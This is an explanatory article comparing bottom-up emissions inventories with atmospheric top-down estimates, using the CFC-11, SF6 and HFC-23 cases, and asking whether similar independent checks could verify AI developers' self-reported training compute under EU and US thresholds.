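# Independent atmospheric and satellite checks on self-reported emissions, and whether they could work for AI compute

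## Self-reports and outside measurements

Governments and companies report their own emissions of greenhouse gases and ozone-depleting substances, mostly by calculating rather than measuring them. An official can multiply the amount of coal a country burned and the number of cattle it keeps by standard rates, then send the total to the United Nations. The gases end up in the open air, where anyone with the right instrument can measure them. Since the early 2010s, independent scientists have several times found much more gas than the reports could explain. The gases included CFC-11, which somebody was still making despite a ban, and methane from oil and gas fields, which far exceeded official figures in several regions.

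AI developers now make roughly similar self-reports. Laws in the European Union and some US states impose duties for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and developers count the computation themselves. Whether outsiders could check that count the way they check emissions depends a good deal on how each figure is produced.

### Bottom-up inventories

A bottom-up inventory is an emissions total that someone calculates from counts of activities or equipment, multiplying each count by an assumed emission rate. The rules for national inventories come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In its glossary the IPCC (2019) calls the counts "activity data" and gives energy use, metal production and land areas as examples. The assumed rate per unit of activity is the emission factor. The whole method is one multiplication,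 repeated for every category and summed:

emissions = activity × emission factor

Suppose a region has 2,000 gas wells and the standard factor is 5 tonnes of methane per well per year. The inventory shows 10,000 tonnes. If 20 of the wells have a broken valve and leak 500 tonnes each, while the rest emit 5 tonnes each, the true total is 19,900 tonnes, almost double. The inventory still shows 10,000 tonnes because the number of wells and the factor haven't changed.

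An emission factor usually begins as an average over a sample of equipment, and that sample may be old, small or from another country. The IPCC collects these factors in its Emission Factor Database. An editorial board checks new entries for scientific robustness, but according to the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, inventory compilers are responsible for how they use the values.

Countries file these inventories under the UN climate convention, and Article 13 of the Paris Agreement obliges every party to provide one regularly. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting substances, chiefly report how much of each substance they produced, imported, exported and destroyed, rather than how much they emitted. A gas can sit in insulating foam or an old refrigerator for decades before it escapes, so anyone comparing these reports with atmospheric measurements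 first has to model the delay.

Companies report their emissions to national regulators. In the United States, more than 8,000 facilities and suppliers calculate and submit their emissions each year, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025). Large industrial sites generally must report if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year (J. J. Keller, *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline*, 2026). In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting for most of these sources and to collect nothing from the oil and gas industry until 2034. It argued that reporting cost businesses a great deal and that the data did not serve any of the agency's legal duties. EPA then moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March to October 2026. The repeal was still not final after that extension, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond in *With Federal Greenhouse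 Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. If the program ended, outside measurement would continue, but many sites would have no official figure to compare it with.

### Top-down estimates

Top-down estimates work back from the gas in the air to the emissions. The various kinds differ mainly in how much of the world they cover.

The simplest covers all of it. Long-lived gases mix through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so a modest number of clean-air stations can establish how much of a gas exists. Chemistry and sunlight destroy a known fraction each year. Whatever the stock does beyond that, emissions must explain:

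emissions = yearly change in the stock + stock ÷ lifetime

Suppose the atmosphere holds a million tonnes of a hypothetical gas with a lifetime of 50 years, so natural processes remove 20,000 tonnes a year. If the stock falls by only 12,000 tonnes in a year, people released 8,000 tonnes, whatever the reports add up to. This estimate is hard for producers to distort because they can't hide gas from the whole atmosphere. But it doesn't show which countries released the gas, and it depends heavily on the assumed lifetime. A lifetime of 60 years instead of 50 would lower the estimate from 8,000 tonnes to about 4,700.

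To get from a global total to a region, researchers use an atmospheric inversion, a calculation that works back from measured concentrations and modelled winds to the emissions that best explain them. They divide the map into cells. A weather model then gives, for each reading at a station, how much one extra tonne from each cell would have raised it. Written compactly, y = Kx + error, where y is the list of readings (less the background level in clean air), x the unknown emissions of the cells, and K the table of wind-driven sensitivities. There are usually too few readings to fix every cell, so the researchers add a starting guess x₀ and look for the x that makes this quantity smallest:

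(y − Kx)ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − Kx) + (x − x₀)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x₀)

The left-hand term penalises emissions that fit the readings badly, and the right-hand term penalises straying from the guess. Researchers use R and B to set how far they trust the readings and the guess. The guess is often a bottom-up inventory, so where stations are sparse, the estimate moves back towards the report it is meant to test. A close match between the two may therefore mean little, while a large gap is more informative because the method tends to narrow it. Errors in the modelled wind also affect the estimate, so careful groups run several weather models and compare the results.

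At the smallest scale, a spectrometer on an aircraft or satellite can measure methane from a single site. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, so the instrument can map the extra gas in a plume downwind of a leak. Analysts estimate the emission rate by multiplying the mass of that extra gas by the wind speed and dividing by the plume's length. With 100 kilograms of methane in a plume one kilometre long and a wind of 3 metres a second, the source is releasing 0.3 kilograms a second, or about 1,080 kilograms an hour. If the wind was actually 4 metres a second, that estimate is a quarter too low. Analysts can trace a plume to one compressor or tank, which they can't do with a global total, but the measurement covers only a few minutes. To compare it with a company's annual report, they have to assume how long the leak lasted.

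### Why a report can be wrong

When atmospheric measurements differ from reported emissions, the reporter may have used a bad method, missed some sources, or hidden something. The measurements alone rarely show which, and the three call for quite different responses.

In the region with 2,000 wells, the method was at fault. The operators counted honestly and applied the approved factor, but the factor was wrong for their wells because it came from a sample of equipment in good repair. A regulator can't punish anyone for this, and the remedy is a better factor or actual measurement.

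Sources can also be missing from the count. The same region might have 300 abandoned wells that are on no operator's list, or a flare that should be burning gas but has gone out. Even a perfect emission factor would not account for these sources until someone found them, because the factor is multiplied only by the sources that were counted.

Concealment differs from error because someone knows of the emission and keeps it out of the report. A factory that makes a banned chemical has a strong reason to hide it, and revising emission factors or equipment lists will not reveal the production. Measurements from an aircraft cannot show whether an outdated emission factor, a forgotten well or a deliberate omission explains 10,000 tonnes of unreported methane. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as inspectors, company records or workers. Treating "emissions exceed the official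 figure" as an accusation of fraud often goes beyond what was measured.

### Training compute claims

An AI model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, through a very large number of arithmetic steps. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one such step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is a quantity, like litres of fuel burned, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second.

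In guidelines for developers the European Commission (2025) offers two ways to work it out. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the hardware utilization, the share of that speed the training run achieves. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilization of 50%, this gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 of these chips would take a little over three weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

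The other way to estimate training compute (C) starts from the model's design. For many large language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 arises because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the model and four in the backward pass. By this formula, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

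Like a bottom-up inventory, the hardware formula multiplies an activity by a factor. The activity is chip-seconds, and the factor is peak speed times utilization. Utilization is the uncertain part, much as the emission factor is for a gas well, although a developer can measure its own utilization and an outsider has to guess.

The total depends on a complicated definition of which computation counts. The Commission wants developers to include the computation used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even for samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Failed experiments, safety tests of the finished model, and the training of a larger parent model whose outputs the new model learns from do not count. Counted and uncounted computation can run on the same chips in the same building, so even a perfect meter at the data center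 would not give the total the law requires.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text, 27 July 2026), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model then counts as one with systemic risk, and its developer takes on heavier duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. Article 52 of the same text requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and to include the information that demonstrates this. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that nobody notified it about. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the threshold, though Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April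 that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

The American threshold is ten times higher. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally included a cost test in its definition of a frontier model. A March 2026 amendment brought the act close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a threshold that another law firm, Davis Polk, describes as identical. In both states the main duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California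 Makeover* (2026). Both laws use compute mostly to decide which developers they cover. A developer that doesn't comply because it considers itself below the threshold is implicitly making a claim about its training compute, but it need not record the figure anywhere.

Regulators largely take the developer's word for all this. The Commission lets a developer use any method that, in the developer's own best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, and expects it to document its assumptions. Since August 2026 the Commission can also demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the same company that produced the figure answers the demand for information, and an evaluation tests what a model can do, which is only loosely connected to how many operations went into it. California's bill once required independent audits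 from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns (California State Assembly, 2025).

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests that regulators ask developers for both the hardware estimate and the design-based one and compare them. It would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so smaller gaps prove little. More seriously, as the study notes, the comparison would not detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates. Records from the cloud company that rents out the chips would be a better check where that company is independent of the developer, but often it is not. Another obstacle is that, by the study's figures, about 75% of data centers are outside Europe.

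A compute figure can be wrong for the same reasons as an emissions figure. A developer might assume the wrong utilization, leave out the synthetic data, or split a run across several cloud companies and declare none of it. But anyone with an instrument can detect unreported CFC-11 for decades because it stays in the atmosphere, whereas a finished training run leaves no such residue. During the run, it draws electricity and gives off heat in a building that a satellite can photograph. Erben and colleagues mention satellite images and energy tracking as ways to find undeclared clusters of chips, probably as a last resort. Finding a cluster would not show what ran on it, for how long or at what utilization, and an outside estimate would have to differ from the developer's figure by well over a factor of two before anyone could fairly call that figure false.

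## CFC-11: a banned gas traced to eastern China, 2012 to 2021

CFC-11 is probably the clearest case of outside measurements contradicting official reports, because countries reported making almost none. For decades, manufacturers used the compound (trichlorofluoromethane), which boils just above room temperature, to blow bubbles into insulating foam and to run the chillers that cool large buildings. In the stratosphere, which holds most of the world's ozone, ultraviolet light breaks the compound apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop making CFC-11 by 2010. Reported production fell from about 100,000 tonnes in 1994 to 32,000 in 2002, 400 in 2010 and 100 in 2014.

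The ban could not end CFC-11 emissions immediately. Old foam and chillers still held about 1.4 million tonnes of the gas in 2008, and a few percent of this stock, which specialists call the bank, escapes each year. With nobody adding to the bank, the leaks should shrink and the concentration in the air should fall increasingly fast. The decline was projected to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002.

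Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the global concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 1.0 ppt a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Most of the team worked at or with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which collects air at 12 remote sites between the Canadian Arctic and the South Pole. Station staff fill pairs of flasks about once a week, when the wind blows from a clean direction, and a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, analyses them on two different instruments. At six of the sites, an automated instrument also measures the air several times a day. The two laboratory instruments and the automated one all showed the slowdown, so a faulty detector is very unlikely to explain it.

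### The mass balance

To turn a slower decline into tonnes, treat the atmosphere as one well-mixed box. With B for the amount of CFC-11 in it, E for yearly emissions and τ for the lifetime, the amount changes in a short time dt by

dB = E dt − (B/τ) dt

Dividing by dt and moving the loss to the other side gives

E = dB/dt + B/τ

Scientists measure B and its rate of change, but they have to estimate τ with models of the stratosphere. The main results in the 2018 paper use a lifetime of 57.5 years.

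The measurements come as concentrations, so they need converting. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air. One part per trillion of that is 1.77 × 10⁸ moles, and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137.4 grams, so 1 ppt corresponds to about 24,300 tonnes. With rounded concentrations, the sums are:

| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 247 ppt | 230 ppt |
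| Amount in the air, B | 6.00 million tonnes | 5.59 million tonnes |
| Natural loss per year, B/τ | 104,000 tonnes | 97,000 tonnes |
| Change per year, dB/dt | −51,000 tonnes | −24,000 tonnes |
| Emissions per year, E | 53,000 tonnes | 73,000 tonnes |

Montzka and colleagues used a model with three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. They estimated emissions of 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000. The single-box estimate is close to theirs for the earlier period but higher for the later one. This is partly because the yearly fall of 1.0 ppt is uncertain by 0.2 ppt, which shifts the single-box estimate by about 5,000 tonnes either way; a fall of 1.2 ppt would give 68,000. The single-box model also covers slightly different years and leaves out the time CFC-11 takes to reach the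 stratosphere.

The assumed lifetime of CFC-11 affects the estimated level of emissions much more than the estimated rise. Using 52 years instead of 57.5 increases both emissions figures in the table by more than 10,000 tonnes, to 64,000 and 83,000, but reduces the difference between them by less than 1,000 tonnes. Researchers can therefore disagree about how much CFC-11 the world emits and still agree that emissions rose.

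Even so, the signal was small. An extra 13,000 tonnes raises the global average by about 0.5 ppt in a year, and each year's average is uncertain by 0.1 to 0.2 ppt. Because one odd year would have meant little, the evidence took several years to build up, which helps to explain why the paper came out in May 2018, about five years after emissions began to rise.

### Circulation as a rival explanation

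A change in atmospheric circulation could slow the decline without any new emissions. CFC-11 barely breaks down in the lower atmosphere. Rising air, mostly in the tropics, carries it into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light destroys some of it, and the depleted air sinks at higher latitudes. If that circulation weakens for a few years, less depleted air comes back down, and concentrations at the surface fall more slowly. An analyst who keeps using the old value of τ then overestimates the natural loss and attributes the difference to emissions. By the figures in the table, a lifetime of about 66 years instead of 57.5 would have the same effect as 13,000 tonnes of additional emissions.

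The difference between the hemispheres helps to separate the two explanations. About 95% of CFC-11 emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes roughly a year to mix across the equator, so concentrations are always slightly higher at northern stations than at southern ones. This gap grows with northern emissions, and after 2012 it widened by 50%. Slower mixing could also widen the gap, but Montzka and colleagues calculated that the mixing time would have had to grow from 1.1 to 1.7 years to explain the change. Measurements of two other industrial gases, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, showed that the mixing time had changed by less than 10%.

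The team also ran three-dimensional atmospheric models using each year's actual winds. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell too fast and the gap between hemispheres didn't grow. When they put in the full increase from the three-box calculation, the concentration fell too slowly. They concluded that circulation had contributed to the slower decline, and that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half their estimate. But the decline of CFC-12 and CFC-113, two related gases carried by the same winds, showed no comparable slowdown.

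Weather explained part of the earlier puzzle. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, corrected the whole record with two such models and found that emissions had fallen by about 2% a year between 2002 and 2012, as a shrinking bank would suggest. Unusual conditions in the stratosphere from 2000 to 2006 had partly hidden this decline. The rise after 2012 remained after the correction. Emissions averaged 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 and 69,000 in 2014–2018, an increase of 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes a year.

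Measurements at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii gave the first evidence of where the new source was. Every autumn, winds bring the observatory some air from eastern Asia, which emits a lot of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, a solvent. Those two gases had risen and fallen together there each autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. Calculations of the air's path confirmed that the samples with high readings had more often passed over eastern Asia.

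Correlations like this can also give a rough figure in tonnes. If CFC-11 rises by 0.15 ppt for each 1 ppt of HCFC-22 in the same plumes, and China emits 150,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, multiplying the two and adjusting for molecular weight gives about 36,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues got 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year for China in this way. They warned that their data could not firmly identify the origin, and later estimates were considerably lower. The method assumes that both gases leave the same places in a fixed ratio, which is hard to check with measurements from Hawaii, far from Shandong.

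None of this proved that anyone was making the gas, but the other two explanations were unlikely. Old foam might have been leaking faster, for instance because builders were demolishing more old buildings, but the share of the bank that escapes each year would have had to double in 15 years. More demolition should also have raised emissions first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Factories that make other chemicals can also produce CFC-11 by accident, but probably far too little to explain the emissions. The remaining explanation was new, unreported production. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland who was not on the team, called it "rogue production" when Associated Press (2018) asked him about the paper.

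### Tracing the plumes

Finding the source required stations much closer to it. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small island in the far south-west of Japan. Both lie downwind of mainland China for part of the year. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol said in Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* that readings at stations outside Asia were consistent with declining emissions nearby. At Gosan and Hateruma, however, the spikes in CFC-11 in passing pollution grew after 2012.

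The researchers used atmospheric inversion to convert the spikes in concentration into tonnes emitted. A weather model releases thousands of imaginary particles at the station and runs the winds backwards, recording where the particles passed close to the ground. This shows how sensitive each reading is to emissions from each area.

Take an invented case with two regions. On Monday the station reads 6 ppt above background, and each thousand tonnes a year emitted in the north would have added 0.4 ppt, while the same amount in the south would have added 0.1. On Thursday the wind has turned, the sensitivities are the other way round, and the station reads 3 ppt above background. With N and S for the two regions' emissions in thousand tonnes a year:

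0.4 N + 0.1 S = 6

0.1 N + 0.4 S = 3

The only solution is N = 14 and S = 4. A single day's data would have allowed endless combinations, so telling the regions apart depends on the wind changing.

Real inversions also weigh the readings against a starting guess. Suppose the guess for one region is 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 7,000, and a single reading points to 14,000 with the same uncertainty. The combined estimate is halfway between them, at 10,500. Nine independent readings like that one would bring it to 13,300. Frequent measurement therefore matters a great deal, and a flask filled once a week may miss most of the plumes.

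Rigby's group ran four inversion systems, built on two models of how wind carries gas. Emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. In their 2021 follow-up, the researchers also changed the starting guess, distributing emissions by population instead of evenly over land, and the estimates stayed consistent.

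Rigby and colleagues attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The source of the rest is unclear, mainly because few stations are near other possible sources. Sunyoung Park, who led the work with Rigby, told Cooling Post, a refrigeration trade site, that the two Asian stations are sensitive only to eastern China, western Japan and the Korean peninsula. Other stations in the same network cover parts of North America, Europe and southern Australia, where the team found no significant increase. The network could detect little from western China, India and most of Africa and South America.

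The size of the unexplained part is uncertain. Subtracting eastern China's increase of 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year from the global increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 leaves about 6,000 ± 6,000, if the errors are independent. Several thousand tonnes a year may have come from unmonitored regions, or eastern China may account for nearly all of the global increase.

Adcock and colleagues (2020) checked the Chinese share separately in *Investigation of east Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*. They analysed air samples collected in Taiwan between 2014 and 2018 and traced the CFC-11 peaks to eastern China. They then used the ratio method, comparing CFC-11 with several gases whose Chinese emissions other groups had already estimated. They estimated CFC-11 emissions of about 19,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, about 7,000 ± 5,000 more than in 2008–2011. This agrees closely with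 the inversions, but the uncertainty is wide and the method depends on those earlier estimates for the other gases.

### Foam makers and inspectors

Reporters and campaigners traced CFC-11 to Chinese factories before the regional inversion appeared. In June 2018, a month after the first paper, the New York Times reported from Xingfu, an industrial town in Shandong, that Chinese factories were still making or using the gas, mostly for foam insulation. Its evidence came from interviews, documents and advertisements. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, surveyed companies in China's polyurethane foam industry, and more than 85% of them confirmed that they used CFC-11. The EIA did not survey a random sample, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much of the industry was involved. But the companies had no obvious reason to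 admit to using CFC-11 if they weren't. Shandong is also one of the provinces where Rigby's group later found most of the increase.

The admissions are evidence that people in the industry knew what they were using, but they don't show whether the officials who reported almost no production to the UN also knew. A government can file a false figure in good faith if producers hide their output from it. In 2022 the Environmental Investigation Agency pointed out that the illegal trade had escaped the Protocol's monitoring and compliance system for years.

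China announced a crackdown in August 2018 and carried out inspections later that year and in 2019, before anyone published the regional estimate. It also tightened regulations and introduced laboratory tests for CFC-11 in finished products, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Protocol. The parties to the Protocol reminded one another of their reporting duties and asked their expert panels to look for the source and for ways to close gaps in monitoring. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, the technical panel concluded that new, unreported production was the most likely explanation but did not say who was responsible.

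The inspectors found surprisingly little, given that the technical panel had estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. Clare Perry, who led the EIA's climate campaigns, told Cooling Post that China had located only three illegal production sites, all fairly small. Larger plants may have shut down or moved before the inspectors arrived, or the inspectors may have missed them. Some of the production may also have been in another country.

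### The fall in emissions

By the end of 2019 the global concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 1.0% a year, the fastest rate since regular measurements began in the 1970s. Both global networks, NOAA's and the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), recorded the decline. AGAGE is an international group of stations that includes Gosan. According to Montzka and colleagues, global emissions dropped by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, between 2018 and 2019. The gap in concentration between the hemispheres narrowed again. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 stopped rising and falling with other gases from Asia in the autumn of 2019. Those gases still rose and fell together, so the winds were evidently still bringing Asian air.

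Park led a companion study of eastern China, published at the same time. A fact sheet on both papers from NOAA (2021) gives these emissions, in thousand tonnes a year:

| | Before the rise (2008–2012) | During it (from 2014) | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 15 ± 4 | 5 ± 1 |

The large margins on the world figures come mostly from uncertainty about CFC-11's lifetime in the atmosphere. An error in the lifetime would shift all three figures in the same direction, so the changes between them are better known than the levels. Eastern China accounts for 60 ± 30% of the global fall, so there may again have been a source elsewhere. The fall in eastern China was again mainly in Shandong and Hebei. The pandemic can't be the cause, because emissions had returned to their earlier level before the end of 2019.

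Park's team also looked at carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11, and CFC-12, which they usually produce along with it. Emissions of both gases from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This is good evidence that someone in the region was making CFC-11 and not just making foam with imports or old stock. CFC-11 emissions would fall later because foam makers can keep using what they have already bought.

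Public exposure very likely helped end the production of CFC-11, but it is less certain that exposure started the decline. In the usual account, given in Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, the 2018 paper came first, followed by the field investigations, the crackdown and the decline. Montzka and colleagues likewise credit enforcement in China and elsewhere after 2017. But Park's team dated the drop in production to 2017–2018, so some of it may have come before the paper appeared in May 2018.

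### Unreported production and missing stations

Nobody knows how much CFC-11 the illegal plants made, because atmospheric measurements detect only the gas that has escaped, not what is still in the foam. To estimate production, Montzka and colleagues first estimated what emissions would have been without any new supply. Leaks from the old bank should have kept shrinking, so the excess over this baseline was larger than the rise since 2012. It averaged 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018. They then assumed that 4 to 10% of the gas escapes during manufacture and another 17 to 50% while workers blow and install the foam. Each tonne emitted at these stages therefore implies very roughly 1.7 to 4 tonnes of production.

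The result is 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. The top of that range is about twice what all developing countries together reported in 1997, their peak year, which is a reason to doubt it. On the same assumptions, unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the global bank of CFC-11 by the start of 2020. For eastern China alone, Park's team estimated an addition of 75,000 tonnes (range 46,000 to 112,000).

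That gas will leak out for years even if nobody makes any more, so emissions slightly higher than expected don't prove that illegal production continues. In 2019 the excess was between 2,000 and 24,000 tonnes. The damage to the ozone layer should be limited. If production has stopped, the episode will add less than 60 ppt of chlorine to the atmosphere, under 2.5% of the total from other long-lived gases. If it had continued, the addition might have reached 300 ppt by 2100.

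Gaps in the monitoring network took longer to address. NOAA wrote in 2021 that the regions behind the remaining emissions were still unidentified because of gaps in observation. Ray Weiss, an AGAGE leader, said in a University of Bristol announcement that the parties were taking steps to expand measurements in key regions. Even China, where the problem had been found, was poorly covered for some of the following years. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) noted a lack of estimates of the country's CFC-12 emissions from atmospheric measurements after 2020, and found that those emissions had kept falling. Since plants that make CFC-11 usually make CFC-12 too, this is indirect evidence that CFC-11 production in China has not resumed on a large scale, but it does not cover countries outside the range of any station.

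## SF6 and HFC-23: the same test on other industrial gases

Eight years before the CFC-11 paper, atmospheric scientists found a similar gap in the reports on sulfur hexafluoride (SF6), which insulates high-voltage switches. Manufacturers have also used it in soundproof windows and, for some years, in Nike shoe soles. SF6 is the strongest known greenhouse gas, and over a century one kilogram warms the climate about as much as 24 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

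SF6 suits the global test better than CFC-11 because almost nothing destroys it. *The global SF6 source inferred from long-term high precision atmospheric measurements* (Levin, Naegler and colleagues, 2010) puts its lifetime at 800 to 3,200 years, so the amount in the air grows each year by almost exactly what is emitted. The German Environment Agency's *Persistent fluorinated greenhouse gases* gives a concentration of 12 ppt in 2025. That is about 310,000 tonnes of SF6, of which natural processes remove only 100 to 390 tonnes a year. The world emits around 8,000 tonnes a year, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *24,000 times more harmful to the climate than CO2*, so the fourfold uncertainty in the lifetime changes the emissions estimate by less than 4%.

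Levin's team found that global emissions fell after 1995 and rose again after 1998. When they subtracted what developed countries had reported to the UN, more than 70 to 80% of the emissions over the previous decade remained unexplained, and they concluded that developed countries were seriously under-reporting. The remainder alone can't establish that, because it also includes emissions from developing countries, which did not have to file the same yearly reports. China now emits about 5,000 of the 8,000 tonnes. But a 2024 study of the United States, Europe and China found a significant gap between estimated and reported emissions in all three, according to Industry Decarbonization's *Super-Emitter of the most Damaging Greenhouse Gas found in Germany*. European emissions dropped in 2018 after the EU restricted the gas, though they stayed above the reported level.

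Levin told Scientific American, in *Greenhouse-gas numbers up in the air*, that countries tend to underreport their emissions to look better, and that only atmospheric measurements can prove them wrong.

Weiss and Prinn (2011) pointed out in *Quantifying greenhouse gas emissions from atmospheric measurements* that reported emissions often agree poorly with measurements, even for industrial gases, whose sources are relatively well known. One of their test cases was carbon tetrafluoride, which comes largely from aluminium smelters and electronics factories. They argued that laws to cut emissions will not be effective while these discrepancies remain, because the laws rely on bottom-up accounting. They also noted that a global total is not enough, because governments regulate emissions nationally or regionally.

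### HFC-23 and the missing reductions

HFC-23 is a by-product of HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for non-stick plastics. To make HCFC-22, a factory replaces two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform with fluorine. In a few percent of the molecules fluorine replaces the third as well, which gives HFC-23, a greenhouse gas more than 10,000 times as strong as carbon dioxide. Few customers want it, so the operator either pays to destroy it or lets it out. The usual calculation is:

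HFC-23 emitted = HCFC-22 made × by-product rate × share not destroyed

Suppose a plant makes 100,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and 2.5% as much HFC-23 as a by-product. If its incinerator destroys 98% of the HFC-23, 50 tonnes escape, but if the incinerator runs for only half the year, nearly 1,300 tonnes escape. The accuracy of the plant's reported emissions therefore depends on the accuracy of the operator's claim about the incinerator.

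China and India, which made 75% of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, began ambitious programmes to cut HFC-23 emissions in 2015. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated that global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but air measurements showed a rise. Emissions in 2018 were 15,900 ± 900 tonnes, the highest on record. Over 2015–2017, measured emissions exceeded reported emissions by about 309 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

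The team suggested that factories might have destroyed less HFC-23 than they reported, or that somebody might have been making a large amount of HCFC-22 without reporting it. A global total cannot distinguish between these explanations, because either would put HFC-23 into the air.

Hyeri Park and colleagues (2023), in *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015*, used measurements from the Gosan station in South Korea to estimate that eastern China's emissions rose from 5,000 ± 400 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 ± 1,000 in 2019. Emissions kept rising after 2015, while China reported large cuts. Eastern China accounted for 47 ± 11% of the global mismatch in 2015–2019. The team compared the emissions with information on HCFC-22 production and judged that known factories were a likelier source than secret ones, which makes failure to destroy the gas the better explanation for eastern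 China. The source of about half of the global mismatch remains unlocated, much as with CFC-11.

These emissions rose before the Montreal Protocol required anyone to destroy HFC-23. That requirement comes from the Kigali Amendment, which brought hydrofluorocarbons under the Protocol, and it took effect on 1 January 2020 (see the industry note *Trends in HFC-23 By-Product Emissions from HCFC-22 Production*). Countries must destroy the gas only "to the extent practicable", so what counts as a breach is open to argument.

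Emissions have fallen since, but far less than the reports imply. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, found that emissions peaked at 17,300 ± 800 tonnes in 2019 and fell to 14,000 ± 900 tonnes in 2023. In 2021, measured emissions were still about five times the reported figure. The team concluded that sources unrelated to HCFC-22 production explain only a small part of the gap, although the size of that part is very uncertain.

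Destroying HFC-23 works when operators do it properly. Rust, Vollmer and colleagues tested this in *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions* (2024) at a Dutch factory that makes fluorinated plastics. They released a harmless tracer gas beside the plant at a known rate and measured it downwind together with HFC-23. Because the same wind dilutes both gases, they could calculate the factory's emissions from the ratio between the two without a detailed wind model. The factory's controls kept emissions low, so the technology is unlikely to explain the high global figure.

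### A German factory and its 56 kilograms

The Belgian chemicals company Solvay declared 56 kilograms of SF6 emissions for 2023 from its factory in Bad Wimpfen, near Heilbronn, the only one in Germany that makes the gas. University scientists estimated that the surrounding area emits about 30 tonnes a year, roughly 500 times as much.

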